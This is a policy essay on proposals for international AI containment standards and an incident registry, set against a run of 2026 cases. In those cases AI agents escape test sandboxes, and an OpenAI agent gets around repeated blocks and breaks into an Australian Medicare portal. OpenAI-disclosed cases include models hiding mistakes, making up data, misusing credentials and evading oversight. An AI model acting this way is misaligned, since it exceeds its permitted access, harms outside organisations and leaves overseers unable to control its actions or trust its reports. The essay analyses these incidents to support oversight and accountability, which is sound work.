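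The companies can also claim to know their own systems better than any official could. The Trump administration seems sympathetic to this view. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Expertise matters a lot in judging how predictable a model is or how much access it can safely have. AISI's incident also shows that government experts can make the same mistakes as companies.

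Checking whether a test network is closed takes ordinary security skills, which exist outside the AI companies. Governments also have something to contribute. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* credits the US government with capabilities "that no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence and secure computing environments.

The best evidence for trusting companies is that some disclosed serious failures when they apparently didn't have to. Anthropic searched for breaches that the victims had apparently not noticed, and published what it found. OpenAI's disclosure is somewhat weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and contacted law enforcement, so OpenAI risked being found out if it stayed silent.

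The other two developers, Meta and Google, weaken the case because they confirmed their breaches only after journalists had the story. Voluntary disclosure therefore seems to depend heavily on who is in charge. It may also become rarer once the incidents are no longer news and companies gain less from looking candid.

Compulsion also has dangers, especially when the rules are secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that major AI companies met US officials in August and that a new voluntary framework for frontier models emerged, which the government kept private. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now runs what amounts to a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. If so, companies face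 pressure to obey rules that the public can't read, which is a reason to prefer published laws to private arrangements.

Not all AI companies oppose legislation. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's June proposal would write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility".

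Voluntary commitments can still be useful where nobody yet knows what the law should require, such as how much freedom to give an agent that has to be online. The case for legal requirements is strongest for simple duties whose neglect has already harmed outsiders. Congress could, for example, require developers to verify that their cyber evaluations are isolated, hire an independent auditor and publish the main findings, with fines for those that don't. Companies could still choose the technical methods, so the objections about speed and expertise would be much weaker.

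## The proposed international body for containment standards

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* proposes an international body to set standards for safely giving a model more access than an air gap allows. A legal duty to isolate cyber evaluations would not specify when a developer could safely reconnect a model to the internet, so until those standards exist, there are no agreed conditions for ending the air-gap default.

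The scientists don't specify which countries would belong to the body, how it would make decisions or whether it would be part of the United Nations. The body's two tasks, writing standards and recording containment failures, complement each other because each failure could show where a standard was too weak.

The standards would also cover alignment, which is harder to standardise than containment. In a letter of 29 November, AISI's leaders told the British prime minister that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). For now, an alignment standard could describe good practice but not guarantee that a model is aligned.

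### What a standard would have to specify

The scientists offer no draft standard. Suppose a water company wants a cyber-capable model to search its 200 office computers for known security flaws. The model needs up-to-date information from the internet because researchers publish new flaws every day. A standard that covered this case would have to specify at least which model may be used, what it may do, what evidence about its behaviour is required and how it must be monitored.

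Approval should cover one version of the model together with its harness, instructions and tools, and should lapse if any of them changes. Otherwise the company could test one version and later install a more capable one. A product name isn't enough to identify the model, because OpenAI's experiment suggested that the harness and instructions strongly affect its behaviour.

The permitted actions might be quite narrow. The agent can connect to the 200 listed computers and read stored copies of three public catalogues of flaws. It can also draft repairs, which an engineer checks and applies. It can't reach the pump controllers, open accounts, send messages or upload files. Network controls have to enforce these limits, because written instructions did not always stop Mythos 5. The standard also has to cover the service that supplies the stored copies, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a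 service that was meant only to supply software packages.

Evidence of predictable behaviour is the hardest part. Suppose testers run the agent 3,000 times on a copy of the company's network, and it never tries to exceed its permissions. If *n* independent runs contain no violation, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 1,000. A company that runs the agent 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, could still face up to about seven violations a year. To lower that limit to one, testers would need about 22,000 clean runs.

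Even this may be too optimistic. If the agent broke out as rarely as Claude did in Anthropic's records, a test of 3,000 runs would have only about a 12% chance of catching a breakout. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same at work as in tests, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Test results alone therefore can't justify broad permissions. A standard could require more evidence when a violation would do more damage. A few hundred clean runs might be enough for an agent that only reads a catalogue, while one that repairs live systems might need tens of thousands and an engineer's approval for each change. Auditors could then check compliance with the scientists' balance rule.

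A separate program could monitor the agent by checking each action against the permitted list. If an action was not on the list, the program would block it and end the run. The standard should include a test of this program, such as planting 100 forbidden actions and requiring it to stop at least 99. Somebody also needs the authority to shut the agent down and a deadline for doing so. After a violation, the agent would go back offline until the company had found the cause.

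### A standards body or a regulator

The scientists ask for a standards body, despite the headlines that call it a regulator. A standards body could publish all these requirements but could not make the water company follow them, whereas a regulator could demand the test records, send inspectors, order the company to disconnect the agent and fine it for refusing.

Standards often gain force when others adopt them. A government can write a standard into law, an insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores it, and a customer can require it in a contract. The international body could therefore stay small and technical while national authorities enforced its standards. Governments would find this easier to accept because they would give up no authority, but enforcement would vary as much as their laws do.

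Preventing some of the summer's failures probably didn't require a regulator. A shared checklist specifying who had to check the connection might have been enough for the tests at Irregular. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July is different, because the company could have persuaded itself to ignore a voluntary standard, but a regulator could have ordered it to keep the tests stopped.

### Other proposals from 2026

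Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, each proposed a new body before the scientists published their letter. Staff at AI companies and a group of national leaders also called for international action, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did so in November.

| Proposal | Participants | Scope | Powers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
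| Scientists' body (October) | Not specified | Containment, alignment and a record of failures | Writes standards and keeps records | None named |
| Solomon's "technology stability board" (September) | International, with early talks among the G7 | Testing, evaluation, release and incident reports | Reportedly regulates these activities | No details |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | US-led, covering frontier models from any country | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour before release | Sets thresholds and tests models | Voluntary at first, later a condition for entering the US market |
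| Company staff's call (July) | An international effort with US support | The pace of automated AI research | Develops tools for slowing it, with no body named | None named |
| National leaders' call (September) | United Nations members | Frontier AI in general | Sets standards, enables verification and convenes states | None named |
| Burnham's "Manchester Compact" (November) | G20 members | Human control, openness, independent checks and misuse | An agreement, with no new body named | None named |

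Solomon's board is probably the most powerful of these as proposed, but public descriptions of it differ somewhat. BetaKit reports that it would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models. That could presumably let it keep a model off the market, which goes far beyond the scientists' request. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) instead reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, which could be much weaker.

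Hassabis gives the most detailed design in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as an industry-funded, self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the commission would also oversee the AI body.

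Hassabis wants the body to choose benchmarks and treat any model above certain scores as a frontier model. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests, and would look for dangerous hacking and biology skills, attempts to get past safeguards, and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would then be much closer to a regulator, although Hassabis calls it a standards body throughout.

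A review before release would have come too late to prevent breaches that happened during testing. OpenAI's research model might never have been reviewed, since the company never meant to release it. Hassabis would encourage laboratories to maintain strong internal security, but would require testing only for deployment. The scientists' standards would apply earlier, when a developer first gives a cyber-capable model access to anything outside its sandbox.

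The company staff were more worried about speed than about leaky test environments. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories when the staff published their statement on 28 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, gave 1,224 a day later. The staff feared that AI systems that automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" this work.

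The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz pointed out that people could sign it without believing a slowdown was necessary yet, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague.

Containment standards would not slow AI research much, and a developer could still run a badly isolated test during a slowdown. But both proposals require outsiders to confirm what happens inside a laboratory, and an inspector who can verify that a training run has stopped could probably also verify that a test network is closed. The body Hassabis proposes would serve both aims, since it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the risks became serious enough.

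*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is closest to the scientists' proposal. In it, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed agreed capability thresholds. Verification would give the institution a stronger role than the scientists propose, but the call does not commit anyone to creating it. The leaders also asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts.

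Burnham's proposal is an agreement between governments. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

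The first three overlap with the letter, but none mentions containment or air gaps. Burnham has asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI could work faster than a new organisation, and it learned a lot about containment from its own failure. But other countries may hesitate to accept standards drafted by one government's institute.

### Participation by the United States and China

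A body without US support would have trouble getting records from the developers behind the summer's breaches, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all American companies. The United States looks unlikely to support anything resembling an international regulator. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral risk framework with independent oversight in the same debate.

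A body that only writes standards might avoid part of this objection, because American companies could follow its standards without their government joining, and other countries could require them in their own markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company leaders Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman all wanted outside testing of frontier models and a body with international reach, but wanted the United States to set the terms.

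American leadership would make Chinese participation harder. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries rather than one led by the United States. It also questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive Hassabis offers is access to the US market. A Chinese developer with few American customers would lose little by staying out.

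Neither the United States nor China signed the national leaders' call, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing. Burnham's plan has the advantage that both countries already belong to the G20. But the G20's most recent text on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with what AI could do for productivity and industrial growth. Burnham would have to persuade many of the same governments to put safety first.

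In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The summer's breaches had some of this effect, since the national leaders referred to AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but the breaches did not change the American position on international control. Changing it might take a more damaging incident, which the scientists hope to prevent.

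### Secrecy, speed and capture

To write good standards, the body would need to know exactly how real sandboxes fail. Developers have legitimate reasons not to share these details, which could help an attacker or show a rival how a laboratory protects its models. Governments would be even more cautious if the body included both American and Chinese officials.

National institutes could reduce this problem by examining the confidential evidence themselves and passing on only the general lessons. The body could learn, for instance, that a service with a narrow purpose had given agents a route to the internet, without receiving a map of the company's network. But its members would have to trust each other's institutes, which might be tempted to protect important domestic companies.

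The slow pace of standard-setting is just as serious a difficulty. An international committee might spend two years on a standard, and at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow more than 30-fold in that time. A standard that recommended a particular virtual machine could be obsolete by the time it was published. One that required a result, such as no connections outside the water company's permitted list, would last longer, but its tests would still need regular revision.

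Hassabis suggests that his proposed body update its evaluations perhaps every quarter. An international organisation could hardly do that if dozens of governments had to approve each change. Governments could instead agree on the principles and let a technical committee revise the tests, although the committee would then make many of the most important decisions.

Capture is also a danger here. A standards body is captured when the companies that must follow its standards gain control over what those standards require. AI companies have most of the relevant experts, computers and data, so no committee could do without their help. Their influence could be hard to spot in a long technical document. In the water company's case, the standard might require 2,000 clean runs instead of 22,000, or allow written instructions in place of a network control.

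Strict standards can also benefit large companies. Google could easily pay for 22,000 test runs, but a university or a small competitor might not be able to. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most small developers, but a new company about to reach the frontier might still be unable to afford the tests.

Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for his proposed body, because large-scale testing is expensive. He wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and he wants the body to eventually write its own tests without showing them to the laboratories. He says this secrecy is meant to stop developers from tailoring their models to the tests. It would also weaken developers' influence over what the tests measure. A compulsory levy would probably reduce their influence further, since a company could not withhold its money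 after an unfavourable result.

### What governments have begun

No government had created such a body by 5 December 2026, and none appears to have published a founding treaty or a budget for one. Canada has pushed the idea publicly, but its efforts began before the scientists published their letter, so they were not a response to it. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported on 22 September that Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had discussed an international organisation with his G7 counterparts. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported on 3 December that he was still telling reporters somebody needed to set one up very quickly.

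Finland and Norway have said expert-level talks will follow the national leaders' call, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reported in late October that they had set no timetable. Singapore's proposed pilot is narrower and covers only incident-report sharing.

Hassabis had hoped that his proposed U.S.-led body would be working before the end of the year. He told Axios that the signals from the Trump administration were "very positive" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). There is no public sign that the body has opened, and under the September accord each company hires its own auditor instead.

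Burnham wants a G20 deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI's standards for the Miami meeting should arrive much sooner. If they cover containment, they may be the first official draft that other governments can compare with the scientists' proposal.

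## The proposed incident registry and the Australian Medicare breach

The international body proposed by the scientists would also keep an incident registry, to which organisations would report containment failures. An Australian case shows what can happen without one. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later.

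### What the agent did

According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had given the agent, an internal model, a question about public spending on medicine, not a hacking test. The agent ran into repeated blocks and found a way around them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

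On the Medicare server, the agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had kept a way back in. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said that the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with the agent creating a file on it. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems.

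### Where the 84 days went

Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November, together with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account, give an unusually exact timeline:

- 18 June (already 19 June in Australia): the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs.
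- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency finds the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the portal has a flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate.
- 19 September: the news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.
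- 24 September: Albanese announces the breach.

About 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, and about 29 more passed before the email. A duty to report within a few days of discovery could have removed most of the second delay, but only better monitoring would have shortened the first. Better monitoring would also have been needed to shorten the delay in finding Anthropic's January breach, which the company did not discover until August.

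Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its explanation is understandable but weak, because the agency could still confirm the flaw in mid-September. OpenAI apparently knew about an open flaw in a government server for about four weeks without telling the people who could fix it.

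Services Australia was also slow, first contacting OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. A reporting rule therefore must specify where reports go and who reads them, as well as when companies have to send them.

### The Australian government's response

Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He set up a taskforce to review the incident, referred it to parliament's committee on AI and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police. Officials also ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

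OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

On 10 November Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes him as saying that its direct implications were minor but that similar incidents elsewhere might be more serious. He announced a new regulator and a law setting mandatory standards for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists three main requirements for these companies: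 to allow independent evaluation of their models, to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and to rapidly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that failed to comply.

The plan goes further than the taskforce's advice on reporting. The third of the taskforce's 18 recommendations, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that acceptance creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. Legislation is due in 2027, so a developer that repeated OpenAI's conduct in December 2026 would still face no Australian deadline written for such a case.

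The taskforce also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Some Australian AI experts want OpenAI prosecuted under existing law. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

### OpenAI's own published cases

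On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and promised to disclose such cases more systematically. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under a new disclosure framework. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News).

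All six incidents OpenAI disclosed came from training or evaluation. Models tried to conceal mistakes, made up data and acted without permission. They also misused credentials and moved files online, and none of them had been released (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). OpenAI also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This process may matter as much as the public reports, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs that never reached the people in charge before the Hugging Face breach.

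Altman said in early October that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The last four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", although it had taken months to discover and disclose them.

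These reports are the closest any developer has come to the registry the scientists proposed, and they show that a company can publish embarrassing cases without giving attackers much help. But OpenAI decides which cases to include, how to rate them and when to publish. Other companies have no obligation to publish such reports, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's models misbehave more than its competitors' or whether OpenAI just looks harder for misbehavior and reports more of it.

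### What the registry would record

The reporting rule in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* doesn't specify who has to report a containment failure. After Claude's breaches, Anthropic and Irregular could each have assumed that the other would file the report. Requiring both to report would avoid this, and the body receiving the reports could merge duplicates.

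The scientists' recommendation also doesn't require developers to warn the organisation their model breached. A developer could comply by reporting the breach only to the international body. That body would presumably pass the warning on, but the scientists don't give it that task. In the Medicare case, warning Services Australia was more urgent than anything a registry could have done with the information.

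The main benefit for other developers would be early warning. OpenAI's agents first used the company's package service to reach the internet in May. If OpenAI had recorded this in a registry within a week or two, AISI would have had well over a month to reconsider open internet access before its July evaluation. AISI might have gone ahead anyway, as it did after the Hugging Face disclosure, but a second warning could have reached different people at the institute.

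A registry could also reveal patterns that no single company can see. For example, a body that held the victims' names in confidence could find out in minutes whether Anthropic's and Google's models had attacked the same company.

However, a record limited to containment failures would miss many of OpenAI's 19 cases, because a model can make up data or hide a mistake without acting on any system outside its limits. The body would need to know about such behaviour to write good alignment standards. The recommendation from Australia's taskforce is wider, covering "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents.

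### Candour and blame

The scientists want publication to serve both learning and accountability, and these aims conflict most when a company describes its own mistakes. Explaining which warnings staff ignored and who decided to continue would help other developers, but it would also give prosecutors valuable evidence that the company failed to take reasonable steps. OpenAI received a subpoena in the week it published its review of the Hugging Face breach, so a lawyer advising the next developer may well recommend a shorter review.

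Blame can also discourage a company from reporting at all. Suppose a developer finds that its agent entered another firm's server, the fine for such a breach is £1 million, and there is a 10% chance of anyone else finding out. Reporting would cost £1 million and staying silent would cost £100,000 on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. A regulator could change this by fining concealed breaches more than £10 million, or by fining companies that report promptly less than £100,000. But the lower fine would also mean a light penalty for a careless company.

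Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so other investigators can still establish who was responsible for them.

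An AI registry could use a similar division. The registry would receive frank reports and promise not to pass them to prosecutors, while national authorities would investigate serious breaches separately, using their own powers to demand records. Removing names would work less well than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that their employees, customers and journalists could often guess which company a report described. The scientists' demand for accountability also suggests they want companies named.

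Naming the company but keeping its internal account confidential seems a better compromise. The public record could show whose model caused the incident, what harm it did and whether the company reported on time, but not who ignored which warning. This would give up some accountability, especially for individual managers, but prosecutors won't have an honest internal account either if nobody writes one.

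### Publishing before a flaw is repaired

Publishing details of a breach too early can hurt the victim. If OpenAI had described the Medicare breach in a blog post on 12 August, before the agency had repaired the portal, human attackers could have looked for the same weakness. Early publication may also put other organisations at risk, because many websites run on the same software. Information Age reported that several Australian government websites went offline in October for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

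Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's owner privately and set a date for publication, often 90 days later. This gives the owner time to fix the flaw but stops it from keeping the flaw secret forever. If OpenAI had told Services Australia on 12 August, the 90 days would have ended on 10 November. The scientists call for publication "eventually", and a similar deadline would make that more definite.

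Much of what other developers need to learn can be published before the flaw is repaired. A notice could say that an agent doing harmless research got around a website's restrictions, that it was running without the usual safeguards, and that nobody noticed for almost two months. None of this would help an attacker find the flaw. A full technical account can wait until after the repair, and some details may never need to be public.

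Governments will also want to withhold information. Australia published the taskforce's recommendations but not the review behind them, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. An international registry would need an independent way to check such claims. Otherwise, disclosure that is meant to happen "eventually" could never happen for the incidents that matter most.

### The reporting laws that already exist

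The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

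California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who reports | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
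| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms | The same | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
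| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly summaries |
| The scientists' proposal | Not specified | Any security incident involving containment failure | None given | The international body | Every incident, "eventually" |

The existing laws set reporting deadlines but mostly apply only after grave harm. California, for example, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nearly all the harm in the summer's breaches fell far below that threshold. The scientists' proposal would cover minor incidents, but it sets no deadline for reporting them.

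The laws also focus on developers. Irregular and AISI would not normally count as developers, although each ran tests in which models harmed outsiders. The scientists address organisations that test models as well as those that develop them, so their proposal would probably cover both Irregular and AISI.

### Which rules would have covered the Medicare breach

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. If OpenAI discovered it that day, the company might have had to report it within days or not at all, depending on the rule.

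| Rule | Would it have required a report? | To whom? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | AI Office | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice | Unclear | AI Office | 17 August, if the breach counts as serious |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 27 August, if covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, as it was not yet in force | Department of Financial Services | 15 August, if in force and applicable |
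| The scientists' proposal | Probably | International body | No deadline |
| Australia's planned law | Presumably | Australian government | Not yet decided |

Reading program files and creating a test file do not appear to match any of the harms listed in the EU's AI Act. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether running an unreleased agent on the live internet counts as such a test, or whether the reporting duty covers an incident whose only victim was outside the EU.

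The code of practice comes closer, because an agent that breaks into a government server has caused a cybersecurity breach. The code doesn't say precisely when a breach becomes "serious", and OpenAI could argue that this one wasn't, since the agent took no personal data. The code covers a model's whole life cycle, including development, but it is a guide to complying with the Act and can't easily create duties that the Act excludes.

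Three of the four incident categories in California's law require death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare agent got around the portal's restrictions, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach is a harder case because those agents did defeat OpenAI's controls. Lawyers could dispute whether they used deception to do it and whether the episode showed the required increase in risk.

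Whether the Medicare breach belongs in the proposed registry depends on what "containment failure" means, which the scientists don't define. If it means acting on systems outside the operator's intended limits, the breach qualifies. If it requires an agent to break out of a sandbox, the breach might not qualify, because the agent needed the internet for its research and OpenAI seems to have given it access. The first meaning fits the scientists' aims better, because their balance rule deals with models that are online by design and they want a record of when that balance fails.

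Even where one of these existing or proposed rules applied, OpenAI could have complied by notifying an office in Brussels, Sacramento or New York, or the international body, without telling Services Australia. Data breach laws often require notice to the people affected, but they usually place that duty on the organisation that held the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected. Australia's planned law would close part of this gap for incidents that affect Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the taskforce also mentions Australia's work towards common global standards for reporting safety incidents. Those standards could require a developer to warn the victim at the same time as the authorities, or sooner if the victim's systems are still exposed.

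## How governments and the press responded

No direct reply to the scientists from the US government, the Canadian government or the European Union had been found by early December 2026. The main news agency stories about the letter also don't quote any response from the British government, the Chinese government or the AI companies. This is weaker evidence that they didn't respond, because the stories appeared within about a day of the letter's publication and a later statement might have attracted little notice.

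The letter gave governments little to accept or reject. The scientists addressed their air-gap default to organisations that work with cyber-capable models, and they only wanted governments to be consulted about the international body. Governments' apparent silence therefore doesn't mean that they rejected the proposals. Several signatories also advise the Canadian government and could have raised the letter in private.

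Some news stories mentioned officials' earlier statements alongside the letter, which made them look like reactions.

### Solomon's remark in the Canadian Press story

The Canadian Press ended its 13 October story by reporting that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had spoken to his G7 counterparts in September about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models. Those talks took place three weeks before the scientists published their letter, so they were not a response to it.

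BetaKit made the connection more strongly, writing that the scientists' proposed solution "may already be in the works". This was only loosely true, because Solomon had discussed a board but no country had set one up.

When he renewed his appeal on 3 December, as Karadeglija reported, he made the same case as in September, so the renewed appeal is not good evidence that the letter influenced him.

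### Virkkunen's confidence in the AI Act

*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI. She gave that interview to Reuters on Friday 9 October, four days before the letter came out, although in the story her remark reads like a rebuttal to the scientists' call for a new international body.

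In the interview, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Virkkunen said the Act covers the whole life cycle of a model. She rejected some technology companies' complaint that the rules were already out of date, saying that lawmakers had required risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. A scientific panel of 60 experts would also advise the regulators.

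InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) summarises another interview from the same week, in which Virkkunen also called for international safeguards and predicted that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon reconsider. She mentioned agents that had left their sandboxes and worried that competition was pushing companies to sell products they had not tested enough. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that she had promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, and that the EU had backed the plan led by Finland and Norway for a body to monitor AI safety. Her position before the letter was therefore closer to the scientists' than Reuters' single sentence suggests.

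Lawyers dispute her claim about the Act. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the regulators' powers extended. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The answer matters a lot for the Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved an unreleased research model.

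Even if Virkkunen is right, the Act doesn't make air-gapping the default or require anyone to publish incident reports, as the scientists want. It could give European regulators enough power to punish a careless developer without preventing a tester in another country from repeating the same mistake.

### The European inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European inquiry began before the letter, though Euronews published its story on 14 October, the day after the letter. The Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures in late August, according to Dunya News. Virkkunen had also said before the letter came out that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests for information.

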